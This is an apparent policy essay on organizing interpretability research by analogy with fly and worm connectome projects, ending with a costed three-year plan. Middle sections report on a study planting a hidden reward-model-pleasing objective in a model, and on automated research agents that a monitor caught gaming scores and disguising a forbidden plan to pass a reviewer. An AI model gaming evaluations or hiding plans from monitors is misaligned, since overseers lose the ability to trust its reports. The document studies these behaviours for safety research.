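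Janelia also had a policy on transition money by 2019. That year, Rubin and O'Shea described two years of funding, worth about $1.5 million, for early-career group leaders who did not pass their ten-year review, and about three years' budget for senior group leaders who did not move to another HHMI post. The $1 million offered in 2026 comes on top of the three-year wind-down, so it isn't clearly worse than the 2019 terms. Publishing such terms in advance lets applicants compare them with a university's offer.

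Funders should set aside the money for a wind-down at the start, because a funder who is leaving has little reason to be generous. A team of 20 at $200,000 per person would cost $4 million a year, so 18 months' notice would cost $6 million, or 15% of a ten-year budget of $40 million. Some funders will dislike leaving that much money unspent, but they could spend it on the final 18 months if the project runs to its planned end.

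Allowing outside grants would also help. Janelia's ban on them frees its scientists from writing applications, but makes them entirely dependent on one funder. A funder could keep the ban for most of a contract and lift it for the last two or three years, when scientists need to show that others will support them.

A project's results are easier to protect than its jobs. Janelia will use its fly research to test technology for the fish, and its executive director says it is too early to tell whether Janelia will phase out the fly research as well. Whatever it decides, anyone can still use the male fly map. A project should deposit its data, software and instructions with another organization while the people who understand them are still there, and pay for several years of storage in advance.

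The funder should also state what would justify closing early. Janelia's test of uniqueness is reasonable, but a laboratory can fail it through no fault of its own when other institutions take up the same topic. The funder should say when it will apply the test, who will judge the result, and whether a laboratory that fails for this reason gets longer notice than one that has done poor work.

### Who pays for interpretability in 2026

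No funder has promised to support a single interpretability project for 15 years. The field's money comes from four main sources, most of which commit for much less time.

| Source | Example | Length of commitment | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind | As long as the company chooses | A new strategy or a shortage of money |
| Start-ups | Goodfire, which raised $50 million in April 2025 | Until the investors' money runs out | Too few paying customers |
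| Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for AI safety proposals, worth about $40 million | Usually a few years per grant | A change in the donor's priorities |
| Governments | The NSF's $9 million for the shared computers of NDIF | The term of the grant | Budget cuts |

Companies have the most money and computing power, but their promises can be short-lived. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would give a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team's plans included automated interpretability. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders left. Google DeepMind has also changed its interpretability strategy, although anyone can still download the autoencoders it released.

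A start-up that raises $50 million and spends $20 million a year has two and a half years to find customers or new investors. It may do excellent research, but it will favour tools it can sell over a complete account of an old open-weight model.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a separate non-profit that Paul Allen founded in 2014, shows what can happen when a philanthropic funder changes its priorities. Ai2 makes OLMo, a family of language models, and releases the training data and code as well as the parameters, so interpretability researchers can check whether a feature comes from particular training texts. Ai2's main backer is now the fund that also supports the brain institute. According to unnamed sources in GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*, the fund was replacing Ai2's overall annual funding with money for individual proposals, and would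 probably favour practical uses of AI over building open models. A spokesperson for the fund said that Ai2's mission had not changed and that the fund was still developing its strategies.

At least ten former Ai2 staff have since joined Microsoft, including the core of the OLMo team, according to GeekWire's *Fund for Science and Technology*. They left even though Ai2's programmes for 2026 were fully funded. The funding change is probably only part of the explanation, since Microsoft could also offer other attractions. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* reports that Ai2 still has a $152 million project with the NSF and Nvidia. The released models remain available, but Ai2 has lost the people who knew most about how to build the next ones.

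Scientists at Janelia fear they won't find another job, whereas AI researchers can find one so easily that a rumour of a funding change may be enough to make them leave. A transition fund would do little to keep them. A bonus for staying until a stated milestone might help, as might a written guarantee of computing time, which researchers need as much as their salaries.

An interpretability project should also expect some of its staff to leave. If only one person knows why the team merged two features or rejected an explanation, the next person will have to redo that work. The team could record each label, the evidence for it, and the explanations that failed, much as FlyEM's database records proofreading changes.

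## Testing whether the map explains anything

A project's records are only worth keeping if somebody can use them to explain or predict something. Most funders of connectomes want to know how a brain produces behaviour. Neuroscientists have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, which makes the worm the oldest test of how far such a diagram helps.

### Forty years with the worm's wiring

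The worm's mappers traced its 302 neurons by hand on printed images (Kyllmann and Keesey, *Connectomes*, 2026), as part of a larger plan to relate genes, wiring and behaviour. Jain and Lichtman, who make connectomes themselves, concede that this synthesis "has been elusive". Twenty-five years after the map appeared, *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) still said that the significance of connectomes was uncertain because so few existed.

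The diagram helped with small circuits. Researchers used it to work out how particular sensory neurons drive movement and to choose which cells to study next. The diagram was much less useful for predicting how activity spreads through the whole network.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, directly measured how signals spread between neurons. They used light to activate one neuron at a time in 113 worms and filmed how the other neurons responded. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of those pairs, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

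They then simulated the same experiment using the wiring diagram. Pairs with a large predicted response did tend to have a larger real one, but the simulation was poor at predicting the size of each response. The team scored it with a standard measure:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions ÷ squared error of always guessing the average)

On this measure, perfect predictions score 1 and guessing the average response for every pair scores 0. The wiring-based simulation scored below 0, worse than guessing the average, even after the team rescaled its predictions to fit the data.

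The wiring predicts responses poorly partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they don't touch. In mutant worms with a defect in this kind of signalling, the wiring predicted the responses better, though still poorly. The worms were also immobilized and less active than normal, and the simulation relied on common assumptions about timing, so the low score is not entirely due to the limits of the wiring map.

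A narrower aim may be more realistic. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) simulates only a core group of neurons involved in moving forward and backward. Without any stimulus, the simulated network settles into a state that favours moving forward.

### How a fly detects motion

Flies have produced clearer results, beginning with the detection of motion. A single light-sensitive cell can't tell which way something is moving, so a motion detector has to compare two neighbouring points at different times. In one classic model, the Hassenstein–Reichardt detector, the comparison is a multiplication:

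response = delayed signal from point A × current signal from point B

Suppose a spot of light takes 20 milliseconds to travel from A to B, and the detector delays A's signal by 20 milliseconds. The two signals arrive together, and the response is 1 × 1 = 1. If the spot travels from B to A, B's signal arrives 40 milliseconds before A's, and the response is zero. In a rival model, the Barlow–Levick detector, a delayed signal from one side cancels the response to motion in the wrong direction. Both models detect motion well, so neuroscientists had to find the actual cells to learn which model was closer to the truth.

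Janelia's first map, published in 2013, covered a single medulla column and gave researchers candidate cells to test. It showed which cells send input to the fly's motion-detecting T4 neurons, and suggested that inputs from different cell types come from slightly different points in the visual field. According to *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* (2025), such reconstructions led to a decade of experiments.

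Some inferences from the first map were wrong. Takemura, Nern and colleagues mapped the inputs to T4 more fully in *The comprehensive connectome of a neural substrate for 'ON' motion detection* (2017) and could not reproduce the offset the team had reported in 2013 between its two main inputs. Later recordings showed that T4 receives fast excitation and delayed, spatially displaced inhibition that suppresses its response to motion in the wrong direction. This arrangement is closer to the Barlow–Levick model.

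*How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion* (2019) gives the main credit for the breakthrough not to the map but to genetic tools that let researchers record from or silence one type of cell at a time. This is compatible with crediting the map too, because the map narrowed down the cells worth testing and the tools made the tests possible. Without the tools, researchers would have had several plausible circuits and no good way to choose between them.

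### Predicting activity in the visual system

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues asked whether wiring could predict the activity of individual cells. They built an artificial network of 45,669 neurons belonging to 64 cell types, connected as in the fly. A connectome doesn't show a neuron's reaction speed, its resting voltage, or the strength of a single synapse. The team assumed that these properties depend only on cell type, which left 734 unknown numbers. Without the connectome, there would have been well over a million.

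The team found values for the unknowns by training the network to estimate motion in video clips, without using any recordings of fly neurons. It trained 50 versions and compared the ten that performed best with the results of 26 earlier studies.

Experimenters had already established whether 32 of the cell types respond more strongly to light getting brighter or dimmer. The networks' median prediction was right for all 32, while guessing at random would get about 16 right. The networks also correctly predicted that T4 and a related type, T5, are sensitive to the direction of motion while their main input cells are not.

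The team removed the ingredients one at a time to find out which mattered. Networks with the full wiring but random values for the unknowns still predicted the response to brightness accurately, but not the response to direction. Trained networks that had only a list of which cell types connect predicted activity poorly. Good predictions of direction needed both detailed wiring and training on the right task.

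Even the wiring and the task together did not give a unique answer. One subtype of T4 prefers upward motion in a real fly. In the 50 networks, it preferred upward motion in some, downward motion in others, and neither in others. The average error on the video task was 5.297 for the networks where it preferred upward motion, 5.316 where it preferred downward motion, and 5.357 where it had no preference. The networks that matched the fly did best, but by at most about 1%, so networks with the same wiring and almost the same skill can give the same cell opposite preferences.

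The comparison was also retrospective. The results of the 26 studies were already public when the team chose the task and the simplifications, although the team did not fit the network to those results. Predictions made before an experiment are stronger evidence, and the networks produced some, including that a cell type called TmY3 may belong to a separate motion pathway.

The lesson for interpretability is that good performance on a task is weak evidence for any one account of the mechanism.

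### A whole-brain model of feeding and grooming

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used a much simpler model to simulate a much larger network of about 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives, slowly loses charge, and fires when its voltage passes a threshold. A connection with ten synapses has ten times the effect of a connection with one, and each neuron excites or inhibits others depending on its predicted chemical transmitter. The team adjusted only one number, the strength per synapse.

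When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, or feeding tube. In the simulation, activating the sugar-sensing neurons fired the motor neuron that lifts part of the proboscis. This happened in every run with the real wiring, but in one run out of 100 when the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths. This control rules out the possibility that any network of that size would have done the same.

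The team then tested 106 cell types in living flies. They engineered flies so that light would activate one type at a time, watched whether the proboscis moved, and compared the result with the simulation.

| | Proboscis moved | Proboscis did not move |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
| Simulation predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

The simulation found 10 of the 14 types that move the proboscis and raised only one false alarm among the other 92. Its overall accuracy of 95% (101 of 106 types) makes it look better than it was, because always predicting "no movement" would have been right for 87% (92 of 106).

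Of the 164 predictions the team could check, 91% agreed with experiments. The figure was 84% without the 106 cell types, for which "no" was usually the correct answer.

Some of the best evidence comes from a case where simply reading the wiring would have misled people. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. The simulation predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the grooming neuron, and recordings from flies confirmed this, although anyone looking at the synapse counts would expect both groups to activate it. A likely reason is that the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit the grooming neuron, but the team has not yet tested this in living flies.

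The simulation also predicted that a little-understood class of taste neurons would discourage feeding, contrary to earlier work that had suggested they attract flies to low concentrations of salt. As predicted, activating these neurons in flies made the insects less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar.

The model's failures also make sense. Every simulated neuron is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. The model therefore missed a cell type that probably works by releasing another neuron from inhibition. It also failed on a cell type that appears to use slower chemical signals, which the model leaves out. The same kind of omission hurt predictions in the worm.

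Other groups have made similar predictions. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) proposed from the wiring alone that a group of cells in the fly's visual system detects the orientation of shapes. Kyllmann and Keesey report that recordings later confirmed a role for some of them. They also describe a simulation of the male nerve cord that identified an untested neuron as a source of rhythmic leg movement. When experimenters activated that neuron, the legs moved rhythmically.

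Kyllmann and Keesey conclude that connectomes have been "necessary but rarely sufficient" for explaining a circuit. Their review covers dozens of studies but gives no success rate, and researchers are less likely to publish failed predictions. Shiu and colleagues' count of correct and incorrect predictions is more informative for a funder than a longer list of successes.

### The objection that a map is not an explanation

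In *Promisomics and the Short-Circuiting of Mind* (2021), the neuroscientist Gomez-Marin objects to the claims made for brain maps in *The Mind of a Mouse*, a proposal by Abbott and colleagues. He argues that a map of synapses describes one level of an animal, while a claim about its mind links several levels, and that more detail at one level doesn't supply those links.

He thinks the worm's connectome taught people "virtually nothing" about its behaviour, and that its supporters avoided that conclusion by moving on to bigger animals. He also finds their reasoning circular, because it implies that we can only find out whether we need a connectome by making one. The money and talent that go into a large map cannot be used for anything else.

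Gomez-Marin doesn't oppose mapping, and he accepts that connectomes can help explain simple patterns of movement. The fly results published since then fit that view well. Feeding and grooming involve fairly short paths from a sense organ to a muscle, and the simulation fails where a cell's effect depends on slower chemical signals. Nobody has yet used a connectome to explain something as complicated as a mouse's decision to leave its nest.

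Lichtman answers that people can't know in advance which details matter. In a 2013 article that Gomez-Marin quotes, he and Josh Morgan asked how anyone could understand a brain without knowing its parts and their connections. Lichtman's essay with Jain gives the example of Santiago Ramón y Cajal, who drew many of the first detailed pictures of neurons. Cajal showed only the connections that fitted the pathway he was illustrating, while a complete map also includes those that don't fit anyone's theory.

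Some of what connectomes reveal is surprising. A map of a cubic millimetre of human cortex contained pairs of neurons with much stronger connections than expected, and axons tied in knots. The fly connectome revealed a previously undescribed visual cell type called LT52. Its connections suggested that it stops a fly from steering toward its own moving leg while grooming. Recordings show that the cell responds to the fly's own movements, but experimenters still have to switch it off to test the proposed function.

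These examples support Lichtman's claim that unexpected data can lead to hypotheses. They don't show that a complete map is the most efficient way to get them, and the motion-detection map was productive despite covering only a tiny fraction of a brain.

Jain and Lichtman propose that understanding a circuit means being able to simulate it and predict the effects of changing it. By this standard, the fly models already amount to partial understanding. The proposal makes progress measurable, which partly answers Gomez-Marin's complaint about vague promises. But an AI system could meet the standard without any person understanding how the circuit works, and Gomez-Marin had hoped that scientists would not leave interpretation to machines.

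### Neuroscience's methods on a microprocessor

If understanding is hard to judge in a brain, researchers can try their methods on something they already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) did this with the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. Other people had photographed the chip and mapped the connections between all 3,510 of its transistors, the tiny switches that do its computing, to produce a simulation that could run real games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

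Engineers know that the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for example by adding two stored numbers. A successful method should have revealed at least part of that cycle.

| Method from neuroscience | Result on the chip | Why it was little help |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping parts by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
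| Removing one part at a time | Some transistors mattered for only one game | No transistor is specialized for a game |
| Relating each part's activity to the display | A few transistors seemed to respond to brightness | They had no direct role in setting brightness |
| Averaging activity over a region | Rhythms that looked like those of a brain | They were by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity predicts another's | Some real influences between regions | It missed other influences |
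| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its read–write signal | They revealed little about how it processes information |

The removal experiment is the most relevant to interpretability. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the games, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three. The other 385 mattered for only one or two games. Those that mattered only for *Donkey Kong* perform simple operations that the game happened to need as it started up, so it would be wrong to conclude that they are specialized for *Donkey Kong*.

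Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake when they switch off a component and a model stops answering one kind of question. The last method in the table resembles a sparse autoencoder, since both describe activity as a sum of patterns. A pattern can match something real, like the chip's clock, and still explain very little of the computation.

The study gives reason for caution about these methods but doesn't prove that they can't work on brains. Jonas and Kording observed the chip only while it was starting a game, and used standard methods rather than the newest ones. They suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. They also credit the wiring diagram with making the simulation possible, so their criticism is mainly of what people do after the mapping is finished.

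They mainly recommend testing methods on systems whose workings are already known. Neuroscientists have few such systems, but interpretability researchers can make one by training a model to have a particular property and hiding that property from the people who examine the model.

### Searching for a planted objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes how Anthropic in 2025 trained a language model to please reward models, the automated scorers that developers use to train language models. The researchers first gave the model invented documents about flaws in these scorers, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then rewarded it for exploiting some of the flaws. The model also exploited flaws that it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting, which is good evidence that it had learned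 the general objective.

Four teams who did not know about the objective then had three days to investigate the model. Three found the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts and read the answers.

This is one of the most realistic tests of interpretability so far, because the teams had to discover a problem that nobody had described to them. But it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. The successful teams used several techniques, including sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data, and that data contained documents about the flaws the model was exploiting. If a model developed a bad objective by accident, its training data might not contain such documents.

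A better comparison would give every team the same access to the data and let only half of them use interpretability tools. It would need many more than four teams, which would be expensive with human experts. AI agents like those Bricken and colleagues built could repeat the search hundreds of times, with and without each tool.

### When a simple method does better

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a more direct comparison with an alternative that takes little compute. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They wanted a detector that would still work on kinds of prompts not in its training data, including attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules.

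The simpler alternative was a linear probe, which reads the information directly from the model's activations. It worked almost perfectly, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single sparse autoencoder feature did much worse. One that combined about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but was clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones.

Part of the explanation is that an autoencoder's features only approximate a model's activity, so a detector built from them misses information that a linear probe can use. When the team trained a probe on the autoencoder's approximation alone, that probe also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, so the autoencoder had evidently discarded something useful.

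Other studies in 2025 found much the same. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared the methods on more than 100 classification tasks, including ones with few examples or mislabelled data. Autoencoders sometimes performed best, but adding them to a set of simpler methods gave no consistent improvement. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues found that prompting a model controlled what it wrote about better than amplifying its features did.

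Google DeepMind's team responded by deprioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues described a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team would put less effort into fully reverse-engineering networks and more into specific safety problems, measure its progress on concrete tasks, and try simple methods first. It continued some work on autoencoders, releasing Gemma Scope 2 the same month.

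The comparison with probes was somewhat unfair to autoencoders, because researchers can train a probe only if they already know what they are looking for and have labelled examples of it. Anthropic's auditors didn't know what they were looking for and had no labelled examples, but they could search a list of the autoencoder's features. The results so far suggest that autoencoders are a poor choice for detecting known problems and may be a good one for finding unknown problems, though nobody has measured how well they find unknown problems nearly as carefully.

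### Tests to put in the schedule

Researchers who map a neural network should predict behaviour they have not yet seen, and record their predictions before anyone runs the experiment. Otherwise they can easily pick an explanation that fits results they already know. The 26 published studies of the fly's visual system might have allowed this.

Some of the predictions should be about interventions, since the 50 visual networks performed almost equally well even though they modelled the circuit as working in different ways. A project should also test how interventions affect several behaviours, because a component that seems essential to one behaviour may do a simple job that many others depend on.

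Every test needs a simple baseline that researchers have put a fair amount of effort into. For a neural network, this might be a linear probe, a search of the training data, or another language model given only the first model's answers. In the proboscis experiment, the "always no" rule was right 87% of the time, which made the simulation's 95% much easier to interpret.

The most informative cases are those where the map's and the baseline's predictions differ. Suppose a team could run 200 interventions, each with a yes-or-no result, and the predictions match on 170. If both are right on 160 of those, and the map is right on 24 of the other 30, the map scores 92% and the baseline 83%. On those 30 alone, the map scores 80% and the baseline 20%. Running only those 30 would show which is better with 15% of the effort, although the team would still need a random sample to estimate overall accuracy.

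A project should run these tests as soon as it has mapped a small part of the network. A map of one column of the fly medulla was enough to produce hypotheses that experimenters could check, years before anyone could map a whole fly brain. By contrast, Google DeepMind's team published its comparison with probes after the first Gemma Scope collection had been released, although a few autoencoders would have been enough to run the comparison. The funder should also decide beforehand what happens if the baseline performs better, since a team that has spent two years on a map will find it hard to judge the result impartially.

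## A worked plan for a large interpretability project

Neural networks differ from brains in ways that change how long the work takes, who can do it and how soon it goes out of date, so an organizer can't simply copy a brain-mapping project.

### What is different about a neural network

FlyEM spent more than a year imaging the male fly before anyone could finish tracing its neurons. Researchers who study an open-weight model can record any activation on the first day, and if an experiment looks wrong, they can repeat it exactly the same day. An interpretability project therefore doesn't need a long data-collection stage, and outsiders can test its first results within months.

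The fruit fly also stayed much the same during the 18 years FlyEM took to reach its map of the male fly, whereas the leading language model changes often. The research organization Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single index of AI capability. In 2026 it reported that 17 models had led the index in turn between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. Some of those leads ended on differences within the margin of error, so the true turnover is a little slower. At seven weeks each, about 22 models would take the lead during a three-year project.

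Outsiders are mostly limited to open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag grows if a project stays with one model. If a team chose today's best open-weight model and kept studying it, that model would be about 40 months behind the leaders by the end of the project's third year.

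The last big difference is that AI agents can do some of the research. Janelia's proofreaders had software that suggested corrections, but no software that could read the literature, propose an experiment and run it.

### What AI agents have done so far

The best recent evidence on agents as researchers comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to repair ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to bypass safety rules. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, and posted the result for the others to see.

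The agents tried to raise a score based on how much of the possible improvement they achieved on each benchmark:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half of the gap to 100%. The researchers combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so closing 80% of the gap on one and 20% on another counts as 40%. Making no progress on even one benchmark gives a score of zero. This stopped the agents from doing well by improving only the easiest benchmark.

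The agents improved all ten behaviours. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark they had never seen, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers experienced in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. The agents cost about $4 an hour in language model fees, while the researchers earned $150.

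The comparison favours the agents because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. Chen and Kirchner were also affiliated with Anthropic, which makes the model they tested. But the agents plainly did useful work, and starting them from a human researcher's idea didn't improve their results.

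A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 cases, an agent reran the same method so that random variation might raise its score. Other agents copied a benchmark's format into the training data, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of these methods became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

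Their larger caution is that the agents had benchmarks to aim at, while someone explaining how a network works usually has none because nobody knows the right answer.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using 84 small networks trained to follow known programs. Agents had to assign one of five roles to each of 163 components and then work out what each network did. The best agent got 79% of the roles right, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. A different agent identified 83% of the tasks. The agents' written descriptions of the components were weaker, with a best score of 0.59 out of 1.

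The stronger agents usually began with a sensible hypothesis but failed to test it properly. They planned incomplete experiments, wrote code that didn't run, or left the question unresolved. The networks were also tiny, with an average of two components to explain. In a trial on a real language model, Khan and colleagues gave agents the ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. The better agent explained eight correctly. Newer agents may well do better, but these results suggest that people should concentrate on testing the agents' hypotheses.

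Scoring agents against published explanations is risky because a high score may reflect memorization, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) points out. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a worse possibility, in which agents produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Adding more reviewer agents wouldn't help much if they all made the same mistake.

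### An illustrative three-year project

This plan is an illustration. Its numbers are invented unless a source is given, and a real team should replace them after its pilot.

The project studies one reference model with about ten billion parameters, small enough for a university laboratory to run. Its developer has released the training data and several versions saved during training, and the licence lets anyone keep a copy permanently. A larger model would be more like the models people worry about, but fewer outsiders could check the work.

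Before the project starts, an outside group publishes a list of 3,000 behaviours, each with a defined range of inputs. These might include naming the capital of the state that contains a given city, spotting an unclosed bracket in a program, and agreeing with a user's false claim. The team has to attempt all 3,000. For each one, it publishes either an account of the mechanism, at most two pages long, or a record of what it tried and why it failed.

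The completion test is as follows:

Outside testers will draw 200 behaviours at random from the full list. For each, they will write new inputs and choose 21 interventions on the model, of which seven make the expected answer more likely, seven make it less likely and seven have little effect. Three readers will predict the results from the account alone. An account passes if the readers average at least 17 correct predictions and at least three more than a language model that has seen only the reference model's answers. A behaviour without an account fails. The project is complete if at least 120 of the 200 behaviours pass.

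With 200 behaviours, a measured pass rate of 60% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The second language model is the simple baseline. The test needs this baseline because *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers it unclear whether current methods can deal with the serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

The team grows only if it meets the conditions in the table.

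| Stage | Months | New behaviours | Checkers | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 1–6 | 150 | 2 | 20 of 50 sampled behaviours pass, and checking takes at most 12 hours on average |
| First scale-up | 7–18 | 600 | 4 | 50 of 100 sampled behaviours pass, checking is no slower than in the pilot, and 20 of 50 accepted accounts also work on a newer model |
| Second scale-up | 19–33 | 2,250 | 12 | All the behaviours have an account or a recorded failure |
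| Final test | 34–36 | None | None | 120 of 200 pass |

The outside group chooses the behaviours for each stage at random, so the team can't leave the difficult ones until last. In the pilot, the team randomly assigns half of the behaviours to checkers who use agents and half to checkers who don't, so it can directly measure how much time the agents save. The early pass marks are lower because the methods should improve and because a sample of 50 has a margin of error of about 14 points.

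If checking takes longer than planned but the accounts are good, the board can shorten the list. It should remove behaviours at random, since the team would prefer to drop the ones it couldn't explain.

### The labour arithmetic

Agents draft the accounts in this plan, and people check them. A checker reads the draft, repeats the most important interventions, looks for inputs on which the account fails, and accepts or rejects it. Nobody has good measurements of how long this takes, so the plan assumes ten hours. It also assumes 1,500 hours of checking per person per year, because FlyEM's working year of 2,000 hours leaves little time for holidays, meetings or training. The calculation is:

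person-years = explanations × hours to check each ÷ working hours per year

3,000 × 10 ÷ 1,500 = 20 person-years

The second scale-up accounts for 15 of those years. Twelve checkers can complete it in 15 months.

The total depends heavily on how well automation works:

| What happens | Hours per explanation | Person-years | Checkers in second scale-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting assumption holds | 10 | 20 | 12 |
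| Automation makes all of the checking five times faster | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Automation makes six of the ten hours five times faster | 5.2 | 10.4 | 7 |
| Errors force a second pass at the original speed | 20 | 40 | 24 |
| Checking is five times faster, but errors force a second pass at the same speed | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Checking is five times faster, but people then have to redo it by hand | 12 | 24 | 15 |

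The third row is probably more realistic than the second. Software can run interventions and collect the results quickly, but a person still needs time to decide whether an explanation makes sense. If that takes four hours, the total will be at least eight person-years even if everything else is automated.

In the last row, automation increases the work. This would happen if the fast checks missed so many errors that nobody trusted them, and the team found out only after using them on every account. The team should have people recheck a random sample of the automated decisions every month. If they find many mistakes in the first hundred, the team can stop before the software has handled all 3,000.

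Writing the drafts costs much less than checking them. If an agent spent 20 hours on each behaviour at the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues report, drafting all 3,000 would cost $240,000, excluding the computers that run the reference model. At $200,000 per person-year, 20 person-years of checking would cost $4 million. The team can afford more drafts than it can check, so it should ask agents to discard their weak drafts before a person sees them.

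Agents in this plan may draft accounts, run experiments and reject accounts, but only a person may accept one. Before each experiment, the agent has to record a prediction that it can't change later. Chen and colleagues' agents similarly had to describe each method in writing before they saw its results. The software also logs every run, because an agent could otherwise repeat an intervention on different inputs until one result supported its account.

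### Staff, board and rules

The project has 11 permanent staff and hires checkers as it grows:

- one scientific director
- one project manager
- four researchers who develop methods
- four software engineers
- one person who looks after documentation and data releases
- two checkers in the pilot, four in the first scale-up and 12 in the second.

In the second scale-up, about half of the team are checkers, similar to the share of technicians at FlyEM. The permanent staff work 33 person-years in total, and the checkers work 20.

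Outside testing takes another four person-years, assuming 400 tests of 15 hours each. The 57 person-years would cost $11.4 million, plus computing. A full second pass would add $4 million, so the funder should decide before the second scale-up whether it would pay for one.

A board of seven appoints the group that writes the list and the group that runs the tests. It also decides whether the team has met the conditions for growing. Board members may not work for the project or the model's developer, or receive money from the project. The director attends meetings but doesn't vote. The board publishes its members' names, the test results and the reasons for each decision.

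The team releases its data every month, including accounts, rejected drafts, code, features and the hours spent on each behaviour. It doesn't reserve the data for its own use first, because the model is already public and outsiders can correct only the mistakes they can see. The testers withhold their inputs until a test is over. The board can delay a result for up to 90 days if publishing it would help people disable a safety measure in deployed models, but the board must announce the delay.

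If the team misses a condition, it gets one extension of three months. If it misses again, the project closes. The funder sets aside $2.3 million at the start, enough to pay the project's maximum staff of 23 for six months while they finish their records and look for work. At the end of each stage, an outside archive receives a complete copy of the data and the exact version of the model.

### Whether the results will carry over to newer models

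The best reason not to fund this project is that its accounts may apply only to the reference model. In that case, it will have spent more than $11 million explaining a model that few people still run, because by the time it finishes, most people will be using models released after it began.

Some of the evidence supports the objection, starting with the fact that separately trained autoencoders can disagree even about one model. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) measures the stability of a feature by the probability that it appears again in an independently trained autoencoder. To decide whether two features are the same, researchers compare their patterns of activity using cosine similarity, which for two patterns a and b is:

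similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Patterns that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated patterns score about 0. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts two features as a match if they score above 0.7. That is a fairly demanding standard in a real model, where each pattern has thousands of numbers and two random patterns almost never score that high.

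An autoencoder's overall performance "does not guarantee feature reproducibility", as the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) puts it. A team can reduce the problem by training several autoencoders and basing its accounts of the model on the features that recur. *Unstable Features* reports that autoencoders could be built from such features without losing accuracy in reproducing the model's activity.

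Circuits have problems too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used automated methods to find the circuits behind six tasks in five models. Circuits built from large components contained mostly the same components from one example of a task to the next. But with one of the methods, switching off another task's circuit did almost as much damage as switching off the task's own. Circuits built from single neurons were specific to a task but varied greatly between examples.

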